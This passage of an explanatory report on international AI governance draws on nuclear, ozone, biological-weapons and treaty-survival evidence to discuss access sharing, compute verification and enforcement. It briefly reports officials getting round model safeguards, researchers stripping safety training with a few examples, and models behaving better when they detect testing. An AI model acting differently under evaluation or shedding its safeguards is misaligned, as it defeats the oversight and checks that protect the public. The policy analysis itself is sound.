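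The IAEA applies this distinction through a fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which received its first uranium in 2019. If a political dispute cuts off a country's normal supply, the country can buy fuel from the bank, so it does not need its own enrichment plant. Some developing countries feared the bank would erode their right to enrichment technology. A guaranteed supply of the product can substitute for the technology only if the recipients trust the guarantee.

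### What governments could share in AI

An agreement on frontier AI might ask some countries to hold back from building powerful systems, or to enforce rules on developers they do not control. These countries would expect something in return. The main options for what to offer them differ in how easily a supplier can withdraw them and how much harm they could do. Model weights, listed in the table, are the numbers an AI system learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

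| What countries share | What the recipient gets | Can the supplier take it back? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished services | Use of a leading model over the internet | Yes, overnight | Sudden loss of access |
| Compute | Capacity to run or train models | Easily if the data centre is abroad | Undeclared military or other dangerous work |
| Model weights | A copy to run and adapt | No | Users can remove safeguards |
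| Safety tools | Tests, monitoring software and methods | No | Some tests also show attackers what works |
| Revenue | Money for any purpose | Only future payments | Little direct risk, but no technical capacity either |

Safety tools are the easiest to share, because a country that makes its systems safer usually helps everyone else. Developers may need to withhold the details of a successful attack until others have fixed the weakness. Sharing revenue also carries little direct risk. Under the "windfall clause" that researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020, AI companies would promise to give away part of any extremely large profits, such as those above 1% of the world's economic output. A company loses little by promising this while such profits look unlikely. But 1% of world output is now more than $1 trillion a year, so poor countries could wait a long time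 for any payment.

Finished AI services resemble nuclear fuel in that the recipient gets the benefit while the supplier keeps the means of making it. But a capable model can help someone attack a computer network even if they never see the weights, whereas reactor fuel is of little use for a bomb without much more work. The supplier of an AI service can at least watch for misuse and close an account.

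### Access to American models and chips

Because an account can be closed, access to the service is also an unreliable benefit to promise. On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 for wide use and the more advanced Mythos 5 for a small group. That Friday the American government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic took both offline, objecting that the order did not explain the national security concern, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). By 1 July the government had lifted the controls, still without explaining them to the company, as Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*.

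A government should be able to stop a model that it considers unsafe. But the order singled out foreigners, even though any failure in the safeguards would also have affected American users. The interruption lasted less than three weeks but caused major disruption for companies and governments outside the United States, according to *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026). It also strengthened the case for alternatives. A country that had given up its own AI programme in exchange for this access would have found the exchange worth little in a dispute.

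Access to chips lasts longer once they have arrived, but it is harder to get. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The Biden administration then issued a rule that would have capped sales to most other countries, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. A data centre takes years to plan and build, which is hard for a poorer country to do when the rules change this often.

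Controls also lead to smuggling. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The controls still have some effect, because buyers pay more and get fewer chips. But some computing power ends up with owners who have a reason to hide it, which would complicate any later agreement to check what they are training.

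### China's offer

China has offered poorer countries AI models they can keep. At UN meetings in Geneva in July 2026, Chinese officials and executives told ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and elsewhere that free Chinese models could help their economies, as Capelouto reported. A week later, Xi Jinping called for more open-source AI and criticised governments that stretch the concept of national security too far. The US State Department responded that Chinese partnerships lead to dependence on Chinese infrastructure and poor technical standards.

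Recipients seem less committed to either side. Tanzania is developing a national model that local companies can build on using Chinese or American technology. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM computer. Capelouto found many officials wary of Chinese models that have undisclosed training data and may repeat Beijing's views on subjects such as Taiwan. Users have the weights, so they can change some of this behaviour, but a small ministry may lack the skills to find a subtle bias.

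China's offer partly passes the shortage test. Beijing cannot delete a model that a Tanzanian company has already downloaded, even if relations worsen. But the company still needs chips to run the model, and countries that depend on free releases have no guaranteed access to later models. Chinese developers could stop publishing their best models once those become more valuable or more dangerous.

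### Open weights as fair access

Apart from downloadable models, most countries have few routes to advanced AI that they can control themselves. Gomes cites a 2024 survey which found that only 39 countries hosted public cloud services and only 30 offered the specialised chips that AI uses. China and the United States together had 49 cloud regions with such chips, nearly as many as all other countries combined. A country without these facilities can still download a small model, adapt it to a local language and keep its citizens' data at home.

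The same access lets users remove the model's protections. Gomes reports an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. They did this to both an open model and a commercial one, using the company's own retraining service for the latter. Gomes concludes that restricting open weights misses the real vulnerability.

Closed access still gives some protection, even if a determined user can get past it. The company can inspect the data customers use for retraining, fix a weakness and cut off an attacker, none of which the developer can do once someone has downloaded the weights.

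Gomes argues more persuasively that when governments restrict models and offer no alternative, some users turn to smuggled chips, unmonitored services or providers in other countries. He suggests that subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more of this activity open to audit. His larger proposal is to build checks into chips, so that developers could distribute weights widely while an international body verified how people used them. The checks would not cover the many chips already in use, and governments might abuse the checks to watch their citizens.

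The case for releasing a model openly is therefore strongest when its worst uses would do only modest harm, or when equally capable models are already available. Withholding it in those cases deprives poorer countries of a benefit and adds little safety. The case is much weaker for a model that could give many people a new ability to cause mass harm, because a government that regrets the release cannot reverse it. Poorer countries would suffer from that harm too, often with weaker hospitals and computer defences.

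### An AI share that survives a shortage

For the most dangerous models, governments could promise partners a service and make that service harder to cut off. Drawing on the influenza contracts, they could promise a percentage of capacity instead of whatever is left over. Suppose a group of countries has 100,000 chips in its data centres and promises partners the use of 5,000 "subject to availability". If a supply crisis halves its capacity to 50,000 while its own users want 60,000, the partners get nothing. With a binding 5% share, they would still get 2,500.

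Contracts with companies would not be enough, because a government can override them, as India did with vaccine exports and the United States did with Anthropic's models. Supplying governments would have to promise not to block their partners' share. They could keep an exception for real danger, provided they gave the partners a reason and stopped domestic users as well. Placing some of the computers in a third country would add protection, as the fuel bank does for uranium. The host country would then have to guard the model weights against theft, and would gain some power over the supply.

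Pooling compute among countries outside the United States and China, as Chatham House recommends, would reduce this dependence without giving every country a frontier model. An African project already plans to develop models in African languages and charge for its services in local currencies. The members would still have to import most of their chips.

Partners could test a supplier's promise before a crisis by drawing their full share for a week each year, at a time the supplier did not choose, and publishing how much arrived.

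## Rewards, checks and penalties that hold members to their promises

A yearly test can show that a supplier has broken its promise to share AI capacity, but it gives the supplier little reason to keep the promise. Many treaties rely on little more than promises, and the statistical evidence that they work is poor. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman describe their 2022 meta-analysis with colleagues, in which treaties on trade and finance generally achieved what governments intended. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable benefit on average.

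### What the treaty studies can show

The team screened 24,096 records, found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, and pooled the 82 that reported enough detail. Surprisingly, joining the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which set the post-war trade rules, was associated with less child labour, while joining the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing little will happen if they break them.

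The researchers also compared four ways of holding members accountable. Outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, did better than treaties without it. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement.

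The evidence does not fully support that advice. Yun reported in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* that only two of the five environmental treaties had enforcement, and none of the 28 on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did. The case for penalties outside trade and finance therefore rests on two treaties, which may have differed in other ways. Nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement, but Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that these treaties worked with or without it.

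Pooling such different treaties causes other problems. To compare outcomes as unlike as child labour and foreign investment, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, which measures how clearly a result differs from zero. A treaty that did only a little good can therefore score well if researchers had plenty of data. Governments also choose which treaties to join, and Simmons, a political scientist who studies compliance, calls the methods of correcting for this "highly imperfect". Averages also hide the extremes. Hovi and Skodvin (2017), in *Why the United States Supports International Enforcement for Some Treaties*, count both the Montreal Protocol and the Kyoto Protocol among the treaties with enforcement, but only the Montreal Protocol came close to solving its problem.

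The meta-analysis gives stronger evidence that signing a treaty often changes little than that penalties would fix this. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman explains that effects were largest in studies that measured them from signing, much smaller after ratification, and absent after the treaty took legal force. He thinks the attention and social pressure around a negotiation may do more than the law that follows. If so, a treaty against a distant danger may lose most of its influence long before the danger arrives.

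### Unable, unclear or unwilling

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states rarely break treaties on purpose. More often, they do so because the wording is unclear, the government lacks the money or skill to do what it promised, or the economy takes years to change. Officials also tend to follow a rule once it exists, because they have little time to reopen old decisions and anyone who proposes breaking it has to persuade the others. Sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and may not work, so on this view clearer rules and practical help are usually a better response to a breach.

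Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove states generally comply. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that record into a compliance rate. An agreement can also fail completely even when all its members comply. Members of the international whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

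*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that governments may keep their promises because they promised little more than they would have done anyway. It compares them to school orchestras in a district that has cut back on rehearsals. A school board member hears about as few mistakes at their concerts as in a rival district that has kept up its support for music, but her district's orchestras may simply have switched to easier pieces. SALT II, for example, a US–Soviet arms treaty signed in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50% to 70%.

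Their argument implies that ambitious treaties need stronger penalties. In their model, two countries begin with tariffs of 100%. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits of the deal. Two periods of retaliation can protect a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, later found a correlation of 0.74 between the depth of environmental agreements and the strength of their enforcement. This fits the theory, although governments that want an ambitious treaty may also be more willing to accept penalties.

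Some members break their promises because they lack the means to keep them, and others because they choose not to. Poor countries that fail to detect outbreaks often lack laboratories, and a fine would make that worse. But the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution was clearly worded and gave its members adequate time, and some still missed their limits. A treaty therefore needs a way to distinguish members that cannot comply from those that will not. The Montreal Protocol has come closest to having one.

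### How the Montreal Protocol worked

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in most refrigerators and many spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Researchers had not yet proved what caused the hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and aircraft were still collecting the decisive measurements that month. The negotiators relied mainly on laboratory chemistry and on models that predicted a gradual worldwide loss of ozone.

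Their first commitments were modest. Industrial countries agreed to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century and to freeze their use of halons, a group of gases in fire extinguishers. But members also agreed to review the science regularly, and they could tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote, without a new round of ratification. By 1992 they had agreed to end almost all CFC production in industrial countries by 1996.

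Industry found replacements for CFCs faster than many people expected. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water-based products, or to avoid cleaning them. Large chemical companies could sell the new refrigerants themselves, so a ban on CFCs created a market for them to supply. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supported international limits from 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making the chemicals.

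**Trade bans.** Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, and restricted imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. An article in Taipei Times (2024) calls this a positive feedback, since outsiders lose more of their market each time another country joins. The threat was believable because members gave up very little by carrying it out. They could buy the chemicals from one another, and their manufacturers did not want to compete with factories outside the treaty.

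**The Multilateral Fund.** Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, but many objected to paying for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused. In 1990 members set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching. Rich countries pay into it on a scale based on UN fees. Its committee has seven members from each group, and a decision needs a majority of both. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after winning this concession. The fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million, or about $320 million a year.

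Members used both help and pressure when Russia warned in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline. They restricted its exports of the banned chemicals, and donors later paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production in 2000. Russia's economy had collapsed, so the case supports Chayes and Chayes on the cause of noncompliance, but the export limits also stopped Russia from profiting from the delay.

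### The CFCs that should not have existed

In May 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and his colleagues reported that annual emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Air samples from Hawaii suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia. That July a campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, said that 18 Chinese companies had confirmed using CFC-11 to make insulating foam.

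In 2019 another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China had meanwhile begun inspecting factories and prosecuting offenders. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before 2012.

The treaty succeeded in the end, but its reporting system had missed the breach for more than five years. Independent scientists found it because the gas ends up in air that anyone can sample. They could not trace the rest of the increase because much of the world has no monitoring station close enough. No country imposed trade penalties on China. Public evidence and the Chinese government's own enforcement were enough, perhaps because the foam makers' small profits mattered less to Beijing than the embarrassment.

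The ozone layer is now recovering. At its worst, the 2025 Antarctic hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). Weather changes the size of the hole from year to year, so one good season proves little, but ozone levels have also risen over the longer term. However, the monitoring network is shrinking (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026), so another illegal factory could go unnoticed for longer.

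Downs, Rocke and Barsoom doubted that the treaty had achieved much, because most of the early cuts came before countries ratified it. Their objection is reasonable for the 1987 targets, but weaker for the later bans and for developing countries where CFC use was still growing when the fund began.

Few other dangers offer conditions as favourable as those behind the ozone treaty. A small number of companies made CFCs, and the largest could profit from replacing them. The United States expected to gain even if it acted alone. Customs officers could inspect the traded products, and cheating left traces in the air. Climate negotiators used the treaty as a model, but Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) notes that the result was widely considered a disappointment. Negotiators can copy a timetable, a fund or a trade ban much more easily than they can find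 a cheap substitute. The design was reused where the industry was similar. Rabe (2026) explains that in 2016 members extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs, and kept the loss of market access as a penalty.

### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It has no inspectors and only a tiny support staff. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and then expanded its secret germ weapons programme. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

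In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected otherwise but had no right to visit. They could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. They learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992. As the repeated game showed, a delay of 17 years is far too long for the threat of later punishment to deter most governments.

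Routine inspections might not have exposed Biopreparat. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment, and a small sample of bacteria is enough to restart production. The United States made a similar argument in 2001 when it rejected a draft inspection agreement, adding that visits could expose commercial and defence secrets. A right to investigate suspicious outbreaks would have been more useful in Sverdlovsk. When American and Russian scientists mapped the victims in the early 1990s, they found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, a pattern that contaminated meat could not explain.

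Stronger rules would now need agreement among states that distrust one another even more than they did in 2001. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention already provides a legal basis for requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but that consensus on new or expanded duties will probably be difficult to reach.

### What nuclear inspectors found and missed

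Independent inspection matters more in disarmament than in trade, according to *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, because trade agreements can rely on an injured country to complain, while in disarmament every state has an interest in whether a single state is cheating. In countries that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material, seal containers and review camera footage.

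The agency sets its deadlines by how quickly someone could turn the material into a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

| Case | What inspectors found | What they missed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | No loss of declared material | A secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they visited regularly | Inspectors uncovered it after the Gulf War |
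| North Korea, 1992 | Evidence that it had produced more plutonium than it declared | How much more | It refused further access, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | No sign of a revived nuclear programme, which was correct | Nothing important | The United States and its allies invaded anyway |
| Libya before 2003 | No warning of a weapons effort | A secret programme to build enrichment machines | Libya gave it up after secret talks with Britain and the United States |
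| Iran from 2003 | Undeclared nuclear work, after an exile group named two sites | About 18 years of earlier secret work | Sanctions, then a 2015 deal that the United States left in 2018 |

Inspectors have been good at tracking declared nuclear material but much worse at finding hidden sites. After Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered, IAEA members approved a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them test dust and soil for traces of nuclear work. But countries can decline to join it, and the agency cannot punish anyone. In North Korea, the agency detected the problem within months of its first inspections, but the governments it warned failed to stop the programme.

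The inspections were still worth having. They confirmed that South Africa had dismantled its six bombs. They also mean that a government that wants to cheat has to build a separate, secret supply of material instead of diverting it from a declared reactor, which takes longer, costs more and gives foreign intelligence services more to find.

### What inspectors could check for advanced AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is digital, has countless civilian uses and comes largely from private companies. Enriching uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify, but copying a model does not. Chips are easier to monitor than models because a handful of companies make the most advanced ones, and training a frontier model normally takes many thousands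 of them.

Most proposals therefore start with compute. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a system that could halt large training runs. They propose a worldwide chip registry, identity checks on buyers and hardware that enforces limits. Although one of them works for PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt, they acknowledge that some of the mechanisms, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready to deploy.

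| Check | What it could establish | Likely reliability | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Who bought new chips, and how many | Fairly high for new chips, low for those already sold | Smuggled chips and secret factories |
| Large data centres | Where they are and roughly how much power they use | High for the biggest sites | What the chips are computing |
| Declared training runs | Whether a developer's records match the model it trained | Promising but largely untested | Runs on undeclared chips |
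| Outside evaluation | Whether a model shows known dangerous abilities | Moderate with full access | Unknown dangers, and models that nobody submits |

The ratings are rough because nobody has tried these checks on a government determined to evade them. Confidence is highest for large data centres, since satellites can photograph construction and cooling equipment, and electricity companies know where the power goes. But photographs cannot show whether a data centre is being used for a prohibited training run or to run a chatbot for millions of people.

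To check a declared training run, inspectors would need records from inside the data centre. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a copy of the model's weights while it trains. The developer would also record the data and code, and inspectors could repeat short stretches of the training to see whether they got the same result. If a developer had falsified 5% of the stretches and inspectors repeated 50 at random, they would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one falsified stretch. The developer would need assurance that the inspectors could not steal the model, and the method would not cover chips the inspectors do not know about.

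Speed is another difficulty. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention limits of 10²⁵ calculations for a training run and 10²⁰ calculations per second for a group of chips. A data centre running at that speed would reach the training limit in 100,000 seconds, about 28 hours. Monthly inspections, which suit plutonium, would come far too late. Inspectors would need continuous monitoring, or the agreement would have to limit how many chips anyone could connect.

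Any fixed limit on compute also becomes less effective as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI and their colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match today's performance in two years with an eighth of the compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let experts lower the limit quickly and use broad tests of ability to decide when. They do not want to rely on those tests alone, because no test covers a danger nobody has thought of. A model may also behave better when it detects that someone is testing it.

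Several imperfect checks could still deter cheating. If three independent checks each had a 40% chance of exposing a secret project, at least one would expose it 78% of the time. In practice the checks would often fail together, because a hidden supply of chips would bypass the registry and leave inspectors with no declared run to examine. Informants could help expose projects that the checks miss, as the Biopreparat defector did. Giving informants legal protection and a safe way to contact foreign inspectors would cost little compared with redesigning the world's chips.

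### Choosing a penalty that members would impose

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows members to suspend or end an agreement when another member commits a serious breach. *Strong States’ Noncompliance, Absence, and Self-Interest* points out that members are unlikely to do this with environmental or nuclear treaties, because it would destroy what they joined to protect. States that want a more credible penalty need to do some of the preparation before anyone signs.

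1. Set a deadline for the accused member to explain and correct the breach. If it lacks money or expertise, offer both. If it refuses the help or keeps inspectors out, treat the breach as deliberate.
2. Estimate what the member gains by cheating. Downs argues that the penalty has to outweigh this gain, whatever the harm to others. Allow for the breaches that nobody detects, too. If cheating saves $20 million and inspectors catch half of all cases, the penalty must exceed $40 million.
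3. Find something the member values that the others can withhold cheaply. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* distinguishes penalties that fall narrowly on the offender from retaliation that also hurts everyone else. Losing access to a market is the first kind, and answering pollution with more pollution is the second.
4. Make the penalty automatic unless members vote to stop it. Under the old GATT rules an accused country could block a ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. Since 1995 a ruling of the World Trade Organization (WTO) has taken effect unless every member rejects it.
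5. Ask each powerful member whether it would accept the same penalty. If it would not, choose a smaller one that it would.

The WTO also shows why the last step matters. Since 2019 its appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases because the United States has blocked appointments, so a country that loses can appeal and leave the case unresolved. Hovi and Skodvin argue that the United States supports enforcement when it expects the rules to change other countries' behaviour much more than its own. They think the same is probably true of other governments.

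Suppose a small member of an AI agreement hides a data centre. The other members could give it 30 days to admit inspectors, then suspend its chip deliveries and its share of any pooled compute until it lets them in. Most suppliers would lose only a few sales. The same penalty would barely affect the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and it would push China to rely more on its own chips.

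If either of those two cheated, the most believable response would probably come from the other, which could resume some of the work it had agreed to stop. That would punish the cheat by making the technology more dangerous for everybody, so the agreement would need to limit the response in advance. For example, if one side trained a model above the limit, the other could train one no larger than that, under inspection, and both would then return to the limit.

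## Keeping the institution working when members leave or lose interest

A penalty only works on a country that wants to remain a member, and most treaties let members leave. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 after refusing inspectors the access they wanted. More often, members stay but send junior officials, then pay late, and eventually stop meeting. Keohane expected institutions to be easier to maintain than to create, and scholars have since counted how many lasted.

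### How many international bodies have ended

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) no longer existed. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half ended within two decades of their founding.

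Many of these endings were not failures of cooperation, because in 101 cases the body merged with another or a successor took over its work, as the United Nations did from the League of Nations. Members formally dissolved 58 bodies and stopped using another 48. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) excludes mergers and replacements and counts 140 of 534 bodies, or 26%, as having ended.

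Dijkstra and Debre also separated major bodies from minor ones. A major body had at least half the world's states as members, strong powers such as a court, or 50 or more staff. About 10% of major bodies had ended, compared with 33% of minor ones. After checking individual cases, they added five to the list of major bodies that had ended, which raises the 10% figure to roughly 14%.

Neither count shows how many bodies exist but do very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied international economic organisations since 1950 and found that about 52% were functioning, 10% were essentially dead, and 38% were "zombies", which keep operating without making progress on their tasks. The proportions may differ for security and health bodies.

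It is hard to tell a dead institution from a dormant one. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni writes that the Arab Maghreb Union, a North African bloc, stopped meeting in 1994 and revived in 2012. Dijkstra and Debre list it as dead because it has not met since 2007, although its secretariat still operates.

### What the survivors had in common

Many international organisations end during wars and other upheavals. In the 1940s, 29% of existing organisations ended, compared with 5% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *What Kills International Organisations* found that such shocks were most likely to end organisations that were new, that were small or that dealt with who gets what.

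Bodies with many members were less likely to end, which is more surprising, since small groups usually agree more easily. Global organisations also outlasted regional ones. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that a large body has more money and staff, and that a global one remains useful to some members when others lose interest.

Larger bodies may survive more often because successful bodies attract members and failing ones lose them. The main analysis cannot rule this out because it counted members at the end of each body's life. The First World War offers a better test because the 1914 membership counts predate the shock. Of the 47 bodies that existed in 1914, the 31 that survived had an average of 14 members at the start of the war, and the 16 that ended had an average of seven. However, only two of the 19 technical bodies ended, compared with nine of the 12 European ones, so something other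 than size may have saved the survivors.

Other evidence that large and varied memberships help organisations last is mixed. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, examined 150 organisations and found no significant effect of the number of members, but members were more likely to replace an organisation with a new one when their votes at the UN diverged. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni reports that open bodies outlasted those that restricted who could join, but the estimates reverse once size and region are held constant. A club that starts small may therefore still last, especially if it can grow. These findings are compatible with Barrett's finding that large agreements often achieve little, because a treaty may keep its members by requiring little of them.

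Debre and Dijkstra's strongest result is that, in any given year, bodies with more than 50 staff had about a tenth to a quarter of smaller bodies' risk of ceasing to exist. Only four of the large bodies in the sample had ceased to exist, among them the League of Nations and the Soviet bloc's economic council. Staff can broker compromises, find new tasks and look for other donors. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, for example, the agency campaigned for other governments to give more and kept running.

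Staff may also fight to save an organisation that has outlived its purpose. The political scientist Susan Strange cited their generous pensions as one motive. Governments tend to give large staffs to bodies they already value, so hiring 50 people would not necessarily save a body that nobody wants.

Debre and Dijkstra found no sign that clauses on withdrawal, amendment or expiry helped a body survive, but with only 36 deaths in the sample, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Bodies that used majority voting were more likely to die in their first years than those that needed consensus, but less likely to die after about a decade. Perhaps outvoted members leave early, and those who remain have learned to accept losing a vote.

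### When a member leaves

Countries leave international organisations less often than the news suggests. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations, with no recent increase. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave. Many threats are bargaining tactics. In 2018, for example, the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect. Around half of the countries that leave later return.

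*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) covers 532 organisations and finds that neither one exit nor several had a clear effect on whether an organisation survived. Their early draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, concluded that one exit did little harm but that the risk of collapse rose as a larger share of members left. The published study leaves out two small bodies in which the exits themselves amounted to the end of the organisation, which may explain part of the change.

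Which members leave seems to matter more than how many. In the published study, a founding member's exit multiplied the organisation's risk of ceasing to exist in the following year by about five. When an economically powerful member left, the organisation was more likely to survive, possibly because the remaining members reformed it or no longer had to work around a government that disagreed with them.

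The second result is weaker than it looks. The data contain about 100 exits by powerful states, and only 0.7% of organisations die in an average year. Even if these exits made no difference, there would be roughly an even chance that none would be followed by a death within a year. Over a longer period, five of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member died, compared with about a quarter of all organisations. But an organisation has to last long enough to lose such a member, and governments may be more willing to leave an organisation that they expect to still exist if they want to return.

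The result for founders also depends on very few cases. Founders left 74 times, and five times the usual risk implies that only about three organizations ended in the year after a founder left. Some of these exits were probably symptoms of decline. The United States and Brazil left the International Tin Council in 1982 by not signing its renewed treaty. New technology was already reducing demand for tin, and by 1985 the council could no longer support the price. It closed in 1990, and would probably have failed even if both countries had stayed.

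An institution's survival can also hide a slow decline. In 1995 the United States announced that it would leave the UN Industrial Development Organization, which cost the agency a quarter of its budget. The agency cut staff and restructured, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas present this as an example of remaining members banding together. But Britain left in 2012, and eight more countries, including Denmark, had followed by 2017. Because the agency still exists, it counts as a survivor in the data throughout.

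### The exits and shortages of 2026

Three events in 2026 test these findings, but it is too early to know how many of the affected bodies will last.

| Event | What stopped | What continued | Who filled the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order to leave 66 bodies (January) | American participation and funding, on different dates | The bodies themselves, and American membership of the UN and the World Bank | Private donors promised some money for climate work |
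| End of the New START treaty (February) | Legal limits on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | Satellite surveillance and a 1988 agreement on notice of missile launches | Nobody |
| UN cash shortage | About 2,900 posts and part of the peacekeeping force | The Security Council and most missions, with fewer people | The United States paid part of its debt, and spending cuts covered much of the rest |

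The American withdrawal from 66 bodies was smaller than it sounds. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that the country belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations and that only a handful of these are among the 66, such as those for tropical timber and for lead and zinc. Some of the other bodies, including the United Nations University, which published their analysis, have no member states, so no country can leave them.

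The bodies the United States is leaving include the UN's climate convention and the IPCC. The convention requires a year's notice, so the country could not leave it before January 2027. In 2025, Bloomberg Philanthropies promised that it and other American donors would cover the country's share of the convention's budget. American scientists can still join the IPCC's work through universities and other observer organisations. Neither arrangement ties the American government to the IPCC's findings, whereas approving them line by line did.

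Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that an American absence can help the remaining members agree, and offer the Pandemic Agreement as a possible example. The evidence so far is weak, because a dispute largely between European and developing countries still holds up the agreement even after the American departure.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Donald Trump preferred to seek a new treaty, and none was ready when New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty falls outside all the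 datasets because it had only two members and no secretariat. It also had almost none of the features associated with survival.

The UN is at the other extreme, with nearly every country as a member and tens of thousands of staff. It shrank instead of collapsing. The General Assembly cut the regular budget for 2026 by about 7%, to $3.45 billion, and peacekeeping missions planned to send home about a quarter of their troops and police. A study that records only whether an organisation still exists would miss these cuts.

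### Choices for the founding text

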